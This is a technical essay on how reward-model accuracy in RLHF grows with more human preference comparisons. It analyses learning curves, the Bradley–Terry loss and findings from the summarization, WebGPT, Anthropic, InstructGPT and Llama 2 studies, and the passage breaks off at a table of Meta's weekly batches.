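# How Much More Human Preference Data Improves Language-Model Reward Models

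## Comparisons, reward models and what a learning curve measures

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, or score. Developers train it to give higher scores to responses people prefer. Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the main methods for turning a model that merely continues text into an assistant that answers questions. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then use its scores to train the model that will talk to users, which researchers call the policy, or to filter that model's responses.

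In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of labeler hours collecting about 64,000 comparisons. A team with that many must decide whether another 64,000 would be worth paying for. The obvious evidence is a learning curve, which plots the reward model's accuracy against the number of comparisons it was trained on. People easily misread these plots, which leads to much of the disagreement about preference data.

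### From a human judgment to a score

Stiennon and colleagues, then at OpenAI, hired people to compare short summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. They then compared the two on a 9-point scale from confidence in summary A to confidence in summary B. In one post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 dreads shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. Summary A mentions doubts about trying on dresses and about the bridal party. It covers more of the post, but the woman never quite says she doubts whether to try on dresses. Summary B, which describes her turning into "a blubbering baby" and offending her mother-in-law, is accurate but omits most of the story. Four labelers chose A and three chose B. The researchers picked this pair from ten contested ones to show how hard the task can be. Most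 pairs in their dataset were labeled by only one person.

Other teams collected comparisons differently. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained a model to answer questions using a web browser, and each comparison took about ten minutes. The labeler rated how trustworthy each answer's references were, marked which claims had support, and then gave an overall verdict. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two replies at each turn. The worker picked one and the conversation continued from there, so a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

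Very little of this detail reaches the reward model. Nakano and colleagues trained only on the overall verdict, merged "much better" with "better", and counted a tie as half a win for each side. Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons with the weakest stated preference and weighted the rest equally. Each remaining comparison consists of a prompt x, two responses, and a record of which one won.

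To build the reward model, developers take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single score, r(x,y), for a response y to the prompt x. They then need a rule connecting scores to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the formula above by assuming that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that item 1 beats item 2 with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the item's score, and dividing the numerator and denominator by p₁ gives the formula. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, which is the log-odds that the first response wins. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024)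 examines whether a rule devised for matching players in games should suit pairs of texts. It emphasizes order consistency, roughly the requirement that scores rank responses in the right order, which Bradley–Terry and some simpler classifiers satisfy.

Training lowers the pairwise logistic loss, averaged over all comparisons. With y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser, the loss on one comparison is

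L = −ln σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives wedding summary A a score of 1.2 and summary B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a labeler will choose A 69% of the time. If the labeler chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeler chooses B, it is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. The correction to the scores is also larger if the labeler chooses B, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap then has size 0.69, compared with 0.31 for A. With all seven labels in the training set, the average loss on this pair would be lowest at a gap of ln(4/3), about 0.29, where the predicted probability of A equals 4/7, the share of labelers who chose A.

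Adding the same constant, such as 100, to all the scores for a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that developers should judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects, and should not treat its raw score as an absolute measure of goodness.

### Pairwise accuracy

A reward model that had memorized its training comparisons would get all of them right, so researchers test it on comparisons they set aside before training, called the held-out test set. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which the model scores the human-preferred response higher. Guessing gives 50%. A "point" of accuracy means one percentage point.

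The measure depends only on which score is higher, so a gap of 0.01 in the right direction counts as much as a gap of 3. It also treats every test label as correct, so disagreement among people limits the accuracy that any model can reach. On the wedding pair, a model that prefers A agrees with four of the seven labelers, and more training data cannot increase that number.

Test sets need to be large because the effects are small. Bai and colleagues held out about 7,000 comparisons, 5% of roughly 140,000. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error on 7,000 independent comparisons is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 7,000), or a little over half a percentage point. Comparisons from the same conversation are not independent, so the true error is somewhat larger. With 500 test comparisons, the standard error would be about two points, more than Stiennon and colleagues or Nakano and colleagues gained from doubling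 their training data. Testing two models on the same pairs helps, because both are scored on the same easy and hard cases.

Measured accuracy also depends on which comparisons are in the test set. When Stiennon and colleagues were choosing among reward models, they kept only the test labels given with high confidence, and set each labeler's confidence threshold to give an expected 80% agreement with the researchers' own judgments. Any model should score higher on a set like that. If one paper reports 72% accuracy and another 68%, the gap may therefore be due entirely to the test sets. The slope of a learning curve measured on one fixed test set is safer to interpret than its height.

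### Two ways to draw the curve

One way to get a learning curve is to train separate reward models on subsets of different sizes. Stiennon and colleagues did this for seven model sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, using between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, a range of three doublings. Nakano and colleagues likewise varied how much of their dataset they trained on; it had about 16,000 comparisons for training.

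Bai and colleagues used less computation by training the model on each comparison once and testing it along the way. The first 20,000 comparisons are all different, so the model's accuracy after training on them can stand in for the accuracy of a model trained on a dataset of that size. One pass through the data gives the whole curve, while separate runs at 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 comparisons have to process 120,000 in total to produce four points.

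The two methods can give different results, mainly because of the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Most recipes lower the rate as training goes on, and this improves the model in itself. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that a run scheduled for 130 billion tokens (pieces of words) has a higher loss partway through than a shorter run whose schedule ends at that point. Mid-run readings therefore understate what a smaller dataset can do. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) isolates the effect by holding the rate constant and then lowering it to zero over the last fifth of training, when the loss falls sharply.

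Both papers are about pretraining, the stage where a model learns to predict text, so applying their results to reward models is an inference, though I think a fairly safe one.

If the learning rate falls during a single pass, the early points come out too low and the last one comes out right, which makes the curve too steep and overstates the benefit of more data. Bai and colleagues avoided this distortion by keeping the rate fixed. Because they never lowered it, their whole curve is probably somewhat low, and its slope could be too steep or too shallow.

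Separate runs also leave more room for tuning. Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model from 3 to 10 random starts and kept the best, because they had found that the order of the data and the initial weights of the scoring layer affect the result. A single pass has only one order and one start. A separate run can also repeat a small dataset several times, but this may matter less than expected. Nakano and colleagues allowed up to six passes and chose the number that gave the best validation accuracy, which was one at all three model sizes.

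Both methods require the smaller datasets to be random samples of the larger one. The first reward model of Stiennon and colleagues trained on 10,790 labels, all for human-written summaries and the output of one early model. The dataset for their last reward model included thousands of comparisons between summaries from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Plotting the accuracy of these successive models against dataset size would therefore mix the effect of more data with the effect of different data. A single pass through the comparisons in the order they were collected would have the same problem.

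### What "diminishing returns" can mean

Bai and colleagues describe their curves as roughly log-linear. If D is the number of training comparisons and A(D) the accuracy, then

A(D) = a + b·ln D

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Doubling D adds b·ln 2 points, about 0.69b, from any starting size. The marginal gain, meaning the gain from one more comparison, is b/D. Take a gain per doubling of 1.5 points, so that b is about 2.16. At 10,000 comparisons, another thousand add about 0.2 points. At 100,000, another thousand add about 0.02.

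On every rising log-linear curve, the gain per comparison falls from the very first comparison. This is diminishing returns in one sense, but it is consistent with log-linear growth. It matters for the budget because each further 1.5 points requires twice as many comparisons as the last.

A stronger claim is that the gain per doubling falls, so the curve bends away from the log-linear one. Hoffmann and colleagues fit pretraining loss with a formula of this type, in which the loss for a model of fixed size is a constant plus B/D^β. The corresponding formula for accuracy would be C − B/D^β. Each doubling of D then adds a fixed fraction of what the previous one added, and accuracy never passes C.

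The strongest claim is that the curve is flat, or at a plateau, meaning that the gain per doubling is indistinguishable from zero. The invented figures below show all three shapes. In the bending column, each doubling adds 80% as much as the previous one.

| Comparisons | Log-linear | Bending | Flat after 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 16,000 | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
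| 32,000 | 68.0% | 67.7% | 68.0% |
| 64,000 | 69.5% | 68.7% | 68.0% |
| 128,000 | 71.0% | 69.4% | 68.0% |
| 1,024,000 | 75.5% | 70.9% | 68.0% |

At 64,000 comparisons, the log-linear and bending curves are 0.8 points apart, not much more than the standard error on a 7,000-pair test set. At a million, they are 4.6 points apart. A team with only 64,000 comparisons would struggle to tell which curve it was on, and therefore whether a million would be worth buying.

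Testing a wider range of dataset sizes does not necessarily reveal the shape of the curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the training set from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, almost nine doublings. It measured the score that a gold reward model (a model standing in for human judges) gave to the best policy obtainable with each reward model, so the result does not carry over directly to accuracy. A curve in the logarithm of dataset size explained 99.0% of the variance, and a curve in the square root of the logarithm, which bends slightly, explained 99.2%. Log-linear growth in accuracy must eventually stop because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but fits this close are a poor guide to where it will stop.

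Whether a learning curve looks flat depends on the test. *WorldPM* (2025) trained reward models on about 15 million pairs of StackExchange posts, using votes as the preferences. On tests of spotting deliberately flawed responses, test loss kept falling as the data grew. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between two models' answers, test loss did not fall for any model from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

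There are three views on what to do about this. The first is that more comparisons keep helping, because the curves rise with each doubling of the data. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite a case in which accuracy was still improving at 2.9 million examples. But they lean toward the second view, that a small, well-made dataset is enough, because they found that 10,000 well-suited examples could beat 140,000 from elsewhere on a general benchmark. The third view is that AI judges can replace most human labels, or that people should label only carefully chosen pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) supports this view by reporting that pooling almost all the popular open preference datasets failed to beat a curated mixture. The disagreement depends largely on how many of the remaining errors are disputes among people, which a larger training set cannot remove. It also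 depends on whether a more accurate reward model produces a better policy, and on what the next point of accuracy costs compared with other ways of spending the money.

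## The case that more comparisons keep helping: the curves of 2020 to 2022

The view that more comparisons keep helping goes back to three projects, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. Each team trained reward models on growing amounts of data, and none reported a plateau. Stiennon and colleagues gained about 1.1 points of accuracy on summaries each time they doubled the number of comparisons. Nakano and colleagues gained about 1.8 points per doubling on answers researched on the web. Bai and colleagues published a formula for conversations with an assistant that implies a gain of either 1.04 or 0.45 points per doubling, depending on the base of its logarithm, which they did not state.

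A reward model with 70% accuracy gets 30 of every 100 pairs wrong. If doubling the number of comparisons adds 1.1 points, it corrects about one of those 30, which is a small gain for twice the labeling. The case for collecting more comparisons anyway is that each of the next two doublings seems to correct about one more.

### Different tasks, different labelers

Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labelers closely. They paid labelers to complete a training stage, told them on some pairs which summary the researchers had chosen and why, and dismissed the weakest performers. Each reward model started as a language model that the team had fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts. The three doublings of data they tested added a little over three points in total. Doubling model size added more, about 1.8 points each time, or about 11 points over the little more than six doublings from 160 million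 to 13 billion parameters.

A separate test on news articles showed a similar gain from model size. The reward models had learned only from judgments of Reddit summaries, yet the one with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with labelers on 66.5% of the news pairs, and the one with 1.3 billion on 62.4%. That is a gain of 4.1 points over about 2.4 doublings in size, or 1.7 points per doubling. Labelers agreed with each other on 66.9% of the news pairs, so the larger model had little room to improve by that measure.

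The reward model had more room to improve on another test. The team asked labelers to make small edits that improved a summary, and checked whether other people and the reward models preferred the edited version. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76.4% of the time and the 6.7-billion-parameter model only 62.6%. Disagreement among people cannot explain this gap of almost 14 points, since the people in this test judged the same edits. The model had a bias toward longer summaries. So with 64,000 comparisons, the model still made some errors that did not come from human disagreement, and better data or more of it could in principle remove them.

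Stiennon and colleagues also tried discarding doubtful labels, which generally lowered accuracy. The model learned less from low-confidence labels than from confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either. These results are probably the study's best support for buying comparisons in bulk, because they mean that even a mediocre comparison was worth using once it had been paid for. They do not show that it was worth its price, since the same money might have bought a better one.

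Nakano and colleagues worked with much less data, at most about 16,000 comparisons after setting aside some 5,500 for evaluation. The answers came from a mix of models, mostly with 175 billion parameters, that the team had trained in various ways during the project. Each doubling of the data added 1.8 points. Each doubling of model size added roughly 0.4, though the team calls the size trends "noisier". Their largest reward model, with 175 billion parameters, is nearly eight doublings bigger than their smallest, with 760 million. Those doublings together added about three points, and two doublings of the data added more.

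They also tried to get more out of each comparison by training the reward model to predict some of the other information that labelers had recorded, alongside the overall verdict. Validation accuracy did not improve significantly. This was disappointing because each comparison took roughly ten minutes of work, and it left increasing the number of comparisons as the remaining option.

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues took a looser approach to labeling. They chose crowdworkers by spot-checking their writing, assuming that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge well. They did not select for agreement with the researchers, and when they checked it afterwards it was poor, at about 63%. They hoped that varied data and "the 'wisdom of the crowd'" would give about as good a return on the money spent as a smaller dataset with stricter checks, but they had no such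 dataset to compare against, so they could not test this. Even with these noisy labels, accuracy rose roughly log-linearly with the number of comparisons for reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

About 96,000 of the comparisons in that experiment concerned helpfulness. Workers made 44,000 of them while talking to an early assistant. For the other 52,000, workers saw responses that a reward model had picked as the best of several candidates, most often 16. The rest of the experiment's comparisons, about 44,000, came from red-teaming, in which workers tried to provoke harmful replies.

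### The Anthropic formula and its logarithm

Bai and colleagues asked whether a developer should invest in a larger dataset or a larger model, and for helpfulness they fitted a formula that covers both:

Accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

Here P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. At 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons, both logarithms are zero, so the formula gives 72%. The largest model the team trained had about half that many parameters.

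Doubling D adds 1.04 points (0.015 × 0.693) if the logarithm is natural, or 0.45 points (0.015 × 0.301) if it is base 10. The table shows both readings at 100 billion parameters. The rows with D above 80,000 extrapolate well beyond the data.

| Comparisons | Natural logarithm | Base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 68.9% | 70.6% |
| 40,000 | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| 80,000 | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| 160,000 | 73.0% | 72.5% |
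| 590,000 | 75.0% | 73.3% |
| 8,000,000 | 78.9% | 75.0% |

Bai and colleagues almost certainly mean the natural logarithm. Elsewhere in the same paper, they give log(64) as about 4.2, which fits the natural logarithm (4.16) but not the base-10 logarithm (1.81). They also convert Elo ratings, the scale used for ranking chess players, into reward-model scores by multiplying by (log 10)/400, which they round to 1/174. That value is correct for the natural logarithm, whereas in base 10 the factor would be 1/400.

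The effect sizes also suggest natural logarithms, though less decisively because the tasks differ. Natural logarithms give a gain of 1.04 points per doubling, close to the 1.1 that Stiennon and colleagues measured, while base-10 logarithms give 0.45. The smallest and largest Anthropic models, which differ 4,000-fold in parameters, would be 5.8 points apart on helpfulness with natural logarithms but only 2.5 with base-10. On summaries, a range of about 80-fold was worth around 11 points.

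The base of the logarithm matters a great deal to anyone planning to buy comparisons. Going from 72% to 75% with the parameter term held at zero requires 0.015 log(D/80,000) = 0.03, so the logarithm must equal 2. With natural logarithms, D is 80,000 × e², or about 590,000 comparisons. With base 10, it is 80,000 × 100, or eight million. A team might consider collecting 590,000 comparisons but would probably give up on collecting eight million.

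The figure of 590,000 is rough. By the formula, a 52-billion-parameter model starts at about 71.5% and would need some 800,000 comparisons to reach 75%. If the 0.72 was rounded from a value between 0.715 and 0.725, a 100-billion-parameter model could need anywhere from about 420,000 to 830,000, even if the line stays straight.

By the same formula, with natural logarithms, a reward model trained on 80,000 comparisons would need about 73 times as many parameters, or 7.3 trillion, to reach 75% through size alone.

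### Where the formula does not fit

The formula covers only the helpfulness comparisons. When Bai and colleagues trained on helpfulness and red-teaming data together, the trends were less regular, which they suggest is because the red-teaming data comes from a distinct distribution. The two kinds of comparison can also favor opposite behavior. A detailed, cooperative reply usually wins on helpfulness but should lose when the request is for help robbing a bank. Reward models trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other.

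With two such kinds of data, accuracy depends on their proportions as well as on the total number of comparisons. The team showed this by changing how heavily the harmlessness comparisons counted in the loss. Counting them two or three times as much as the helpfulness comparisons raised the average accuracy over the two test sets without any new labels. Counting them ten times as much raised the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model but by only 1.5% in the largest. A large reward model can mostly learn both skills without the trade-off that a small one has to make. A team whose accuracy curve on mixed data has flattened should therefore check the balance of its data before concluding that it needs more or that more would be useless.

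The other misfit is harder to explain. Bai and colleagues also trained their models on the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had released. The learning curves changed character fairly sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion, and they could not find a simple formula for the curves. They tentatively suggest that the break is related to the data having come from a model of about 6 billion parameters. A reward model much smaller than the model that wrote the summaries may be unable to detect their flaws, however many comparisons it is trained on, but neither project tested this.

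### Why size beat data in one study and data beat size in another

The three studies differ on whether it is better to add data or enlarge the model. The last column shows how many times larger a reward model would have to be to match the gain from doubling its data.

| Study | Training comparisons | Parameters | Points per doubling of data | Points per doubling of size | Increase in size worth one doubling of data |
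|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 8,000 to 64,000 | 160 million to 13 billion | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 times |
| Nakano and colleagues | up to 16,000 | 760 million to 175 billion | 1.8 | 0.4 | 23 times |
| Bai and colleagues, helpfulness, natural logarithm | up to about 91,000 | 13 million to 52 billion | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.4 times |

For the Anthropic formula, the last figure does not depend on the base of the logarithm, because changing the base multiplies both terms by the same factor and leaves the ratio of 0.015 to 0.007 unchanged. So even if the logarithm is not natural, doubling the data helped about as much as doubling the model size twice on helpfulness.

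The break in the summarization curves may partly explain why the OpenAI studies differ. It falls within the range of model sizes that Stiennon and colleagues trained, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. If accuracy jumps at the break, the average gain of 1.8 points per doubling of model size includes that jump, and a team already using a model of several billion parameters would gain less from making it larger. The smallest model of Nakano and colleagues had 760 million parameters, so most of the jump could lie below their range.

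This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Anthropic models started far smaller, at 13 million parameters, and each doubling in size still added only half a point on helpfulness. The task probably matters too. Nakano and colleagues told their labelers to consider unsupported claims first, then whether the answer dealt with the core question, then extra useful information, coherence and irrelevant material. A model of any size has to learn that order from the comparisons, because it cannot work it out from general reading. Judging whether a short summary is faithful to a Reddit post depends more on reading comprehension, which larger language models already have. This plausibly explains why data helped more in one study and size in the other, but it is a conjecture.

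Uneven tuning is a less promising explanation. Nakano and colleagues put less effort into tuning their two smaller models, which should have lowered those models' performance and made size look more valuable than it was. Better tuning would, if anything, have reduced the 0.4 points.

The gain per doubling was smaller in the studies with more comparisons. It was 1.8 points in the study with up to 16,000 comparisons, 1.1 in the one with up to 64,000 and 1.0 in the one with up to 91,000. Gains would shrink in this way if growth were slower than log-linear. But the studies used different tasks and different groups of labelers, and the ranges overlap, so the pattern might have nothing to do with the amount of data.

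### The head start from public votes

The Anthropic reward models had another advantage that affects their slope. Before training on the crowdworkers' comparisons, they had trained on pairs built from public sources, such as Stack Exchange answers and Reddit comments, where votes show which text people liked better. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had introduced this stage, called preference model pretraining, a few months earlier. It typically used millions of pairs, compared with thousands or tens of thousands in the fine-tuning that followed.

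Askell and colleagues published some of the earlier learning curves for a large reward model. They plotted the accuracy of a 52-billion-parameter model, with and without the extra stage, against the number of fine-tuning pairs. One test used summarization data from Stiennon and colleagues, shuffled and split into 64,000 training pairs and 29,000 test pairs. The others were HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a described event, and five sets of ethical judgments. In most cases the extra stage helped considerably, especially below about 10,000 pairs. On average across the tests, large models gained more from it at 500 pairs than at 5,000.

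Those curves cover four passes over each dataset. After the first pass, the model is seeing the same pairs again, so only the first quarter of each curve is relevant to someone buying new comparisons.

A head start that shrinks as data accumulates flattens the learning curve, because the model starts higher and has less to learn from the first few thousand comparisons. Askell and colleagues prepared the public pairs in two ways, and their results show how large this effect can be. In the ranked version, the model learned that text A beat text B. In the binary version, they put the word "good" or "bad" in front of each text, and the model learned to prefer the correct label for A and, separately, for B. Models pretrained on the binary version were about 5 points more accurate than those pretrained on the ranked version after 500 fine-tuning pairs, but only about 2 points more accurate after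 5,000. Their accuracy therefore rose about 3 points less over that tenfold increase, or roughly 0.9 points less per doubling.

That difference is nearly as large as the gain per doubling in the Anthropic formula, and it comes only from how the team formatted the pretraining data. It is an average over tests that mostly do not involve choosing between two assistant replies, and it concerns very small datasets, so subtracting it from the other figures would be a mistake. But it does mean that the gain per doubling depends on the starting model as well as the kind of data. A team that fine-tunes a plain language model might see a steeper curve than Bai and colleagues did, at least early on, and a team with a better starting model might see a flatter one.

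Askell and colleagues attribute the difference to the fixed ordering of texts that a model learns in ranked pretraining and must partly unlearn when the new task orders them differently. A small experiment with synthetic data appeared to confirm this. If they are right, some of the human comparisons in a fine-tuning set go toward undoing what the model learned in pretraining.

### How far the line can be extended

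The number of comparisons varies by a factor of eight in one of these studies and, over the useful range, by not much more than a factor of ten in the others. A straight line fitted over these ranges is a reasonable guide to the next doubling, but it is unreliable for a dataset ten times larger, and the Anthropic formula shows why.

If accuracy on helpfulness were approaching a ceiling of, say, 76%, it could follow a bending curve of the form C − B/D^β, with C at 76%. When such a curve is set to match the formula at 8,000 and 80,000 comparisons, the two differ by less than 0.3 percentage points everywhere in between. The helpfulness test set held about 4,800 pairs, so the standard error is about 0.65 points. Successive measurements on the same test set share much of that error, but a bend of 0.3 points would still be hard to see.

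At 160,000 comparisons, the straight line gives 73.0% and the bending curve gives 72.7%, so a team deciding whether to double its data would do about as well with either. The line reaches 75% at 590,000 comparisons, where the curve is at only 73.7%. The curve does not reach 75% until more than 13 million. The same measurements are therefore compatible with needing 590,000 comparisons to reach 75% or more than twenty times as many.

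There is a further reason to expect less from later comparisons than the line implies. The formula assumes that the next 80,000 will resemble the first 80,000, but developers collect new comparisons with newer assistants, whose replies are better. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate when they looked only at pairs in which both replies scored highly. Such pairs are closer together in quality, they may take more ability to judge, and the training data contained few of them. More data of this kind might teach the reward model exactly what it lacks, yet its measured accuracy could fall if the test set gets harder at the same time. (The team retrained its models roughly every week on fresh comparisons, partly for this reason.)

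A rising curve also means that the reward model agrees more often with the labelers, including when they are wrong. The crowdworkers at Anthropic did little fact-checking and often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. A reward model that learns this preference gains accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same workers. In one test the researchers wrote, a user asks how American presidential elections work. One reply admits that it does not know, and the other gives a fluent explanation with subtle mistakes. The researchers considered the admission better, but the reward models strongly preferred the explanation. Bai and colleagues point out that text written by people was unlike anything in the training comparisons, which may be why the models failed so badly. Adding such pairs to the training comparisons might help, but another 80,000 comparisons from workers who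 do not check facts could just as easily strengthen the models' preference for fluent, mistaken explanations.

Even so, more comparisons made reward models more accurate at the dataset sizes these teams used, on three quite different tasks and with both carefully trained and lightly vetted labelers. The curves of 2020 to 2022 cannot show whether the gains continue at ten times the size. Testing that took a much larger collection, such as the more than one million comparisons that Meta gathered for its Llama 2 models.

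## InstructGPT's rankings and Llama 2's million comparisons

Two later datasets seem large enough to extend the curves of 2020 to 2022. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs of responses. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, the assistant version of Llama 2, and reported that accuracy was still rising.

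Neither project gives a usable estimate of how much reward-model accuracy improves when the preference data doubles. OpenAI published no curve of accuracy against data, and its total number of comparisons is hard to determine because its labelers ranked several responses at once. Meta published a curve, but the kind of comparisons it collected changed from week to week as their number grew.

### Ranking up to nine responses at once

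For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to judge responses to prompts. Their reward model trained on 33,207 prompts. OpenAI customers had typed 26,584 of these into a trial interface, and the contractors wrote the other 6,623. For each prompt, a contractor saw between four and nine responses, scored each one's quality from 1 to 7, and then ranked them all.

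A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The actual number is somewhat lower because the team encouraged labelers to mark similar responses as tied and then dropped the ties.

The team first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, as if a labeler had judged each pair separately. The reward model overfit within a single pass, learning the particular training pairs at the expense of new ones. Each response in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs, so a single pass trains the model on the same text eight times. Further passes over the data also caused overfitting.

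Their remedy was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training batch, so that they jointly produce one correction to the model. The loss for a prompt is the average over its pairs:

L = −[1 / (K(K−1)/2)] · Σ ln σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

Because of the division, a prompt with nine ranked responses carries no more weight than a prompt with four. The overfitting stopped, and accuracy on held-out pairs improved considerably. Training also took less compute, since the model scores each of the nine responses once and reuses the scores for all 36 pairs. Each batch held 64 prompts, so one pass over the data took about 520 updates.

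To find out whether the reward model had merely learned the tastes of particular people, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labelers into five groups. They trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, rotating through all five. Accuracy was 72.4% on labelers whose judgments were in the training data, close to the rate at which those labelers agreed with one another, and 69.6% on the held-out group. (An appendix attaches the two figures to the opposite groups, apparently by mistake.)

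The 2.8-point gap is small enough to support the team's conclusion that the reward model generalizes to new people, but it is large compared with the gains from more data. At the 1.0 to 1.8 points per doubling found in the earlier studies, a team would have to double its dataset about twice to gain as much. So if the reward model has to serve people outside the group of labelers, 100,000 comparisons from 20 people may be less useful than 100,000 from 200. The experiment cannot show how much less useful, because it did not vary the number of labelers while holding the amount of data fixed.

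Unlike the earlier studies, InstructGPT doesn't measure how much a reward model improves with more preference data. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on all their comparisons, and they used only one size, 6 billion parameters, because training at 175 billion was unstable. Their closest result to a data curve is for a different kind of training. When they fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN, a collection of public language tasks, the reward model's score for GPT-3's answers leveled off after about 400,000 examples.

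### Pairs, prompts and decisions

The size of the InstructGPT dataset depends on what one counts. The table gives totals for two extreme cases, one where every ranking had four responses and one where every ranking had nine, ignoring ties.

| Unit | All rankings of four | All rankings of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 33,207 | 33,207 |
| Responses read and ranked | 132,828 | 298,863 |
| Pairs of neighbors in the ranking | 99,621 | 265,656 |
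| All pairs | 199,242 | 1,195,452 |

The neighboring pairs matter because they determine the rest. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, then A ranks above C without any further judgment. In a ranking of nine responses, the 8 neighboring pairs determine the other 28.

Nine responses can be ranked in 362,880 ways. Eighteen yes-or-no choices can distinguish only 262,144 possibilities, and nineteen can distinguish 524,288. A ranking of nine therefore carries at most about as much information as 19 separate comparisons, even though it supplies 36 training pairs. Errors in these pairs are also correlated, since a labeler who misreads the worst response and ranks it first gets 8 of the 36 pairs wrong.

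A team that ignored the difference could badly overestimate the benefit of longer rankings. If it moves from rankings of four responses to rankings of nine on the same prompts, the number of pairs rises sixfold, or about 2.6 doublings. With natural logarithms, the formula of Bai and colleagues predicts a gain of 2.7 points of accuracy from that increase. Yet the team has no new prompts, and its labelers have read only 2.25 times as many responses. The formula describes comparisons that workers made one at a time, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for pairs that follow from one another.

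The confusion has caused at least one published error. Interconnects' *Llama 2*, a newsletter article published when Meta released its models, misestimated the cost of Meta's comparisons by a factor of two because it counted prompts instead of comparisons, according to a correction.

### More prompts or more responses to each

If pairs from the same prompt improve a reward model less than pairs from different prompts, a team with a fixed number of labels should spread them over as many prompts as it can. Hou, Du and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems in *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024). In one series, they trained reward models on 5, 10, 20 or 40 sampled solutions to each of 11,000 questions. In a second, they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting with an eighth of them. Each series includes a training set of about 55,000 solutions, with five solutions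 to each of 11,000 questions in the first and 40 solutions to each of about 1,400 questions in the second.

They then had each reward model pick the best of 4 or 64 new solutions to problems from the MATH-500 test set and checked whether its choice was correct. Training on more solutions per question helped, as did training on more questions. Among training sets of equal total size, those with more questions did better, and by a wider margin when the reward model chose from 64 solutions. With 40 training solutions per question, the score rose almost linearly with the number of questions.

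The result fits the overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues saw, but the setting was very different from human preference comparisons. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, not which of two acceptable answers was better, and the test measured the quality of the chosen solution rather than pairwise accuracy. Forty attempts at one algebra problem probably repeat the same few mistakes, while forty replies to a request for a short story might differ in many more ways, so a reward model could learn more from a labeler's ranking of them.

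The labeling time also differs. OpenAI introduced rankings to speed up collection. A labeler who has understood a long prompt can judge a fifth response to it faster than a first response to a new one. Hou and colleagues show which training set is better at equal size, but a team paying for labels needs to know which is better for the same number of labeling hours, and neither study measured that.

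### Meta's fourteen batches

Touvron, Martin and colleagues explain in *Llama 2* (2023) that Meta had annotators compare two responses at a time, rather than use another scheme, to make the prompts as diverse as possible. An annotator wrote a prompt, saw responses from two different versions of the model, and had to choose one. They then rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Some annotators judged helpfulness and others safety, under separate guidelines.

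Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about ten times as many as Bai and colleagues had. Public datasets brought the total available for training to 2,919,326, which is evidently the 2.9 million that Shen and colleagues cite as a case of accuracy still improving. More than a third of those examples are pairs of StackExchange posts, and neither of Meta's two reward models seems to have trained on the whole collection. The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and a sample of the rest. The safety model trained mostly on safety comparisons, with 10% from helpfulness data. Meta's learning curve includes only comparisons made by its own annotators, so it covers at most 1.4 million.

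Meta collected those comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Later batches were larger because Meta had recruited more annotators and the existing ones had become quicker. The running totals below are sums of the batch sizes and include both helpfulness and safety comparisons.

| Week | New comparisons | Running total | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
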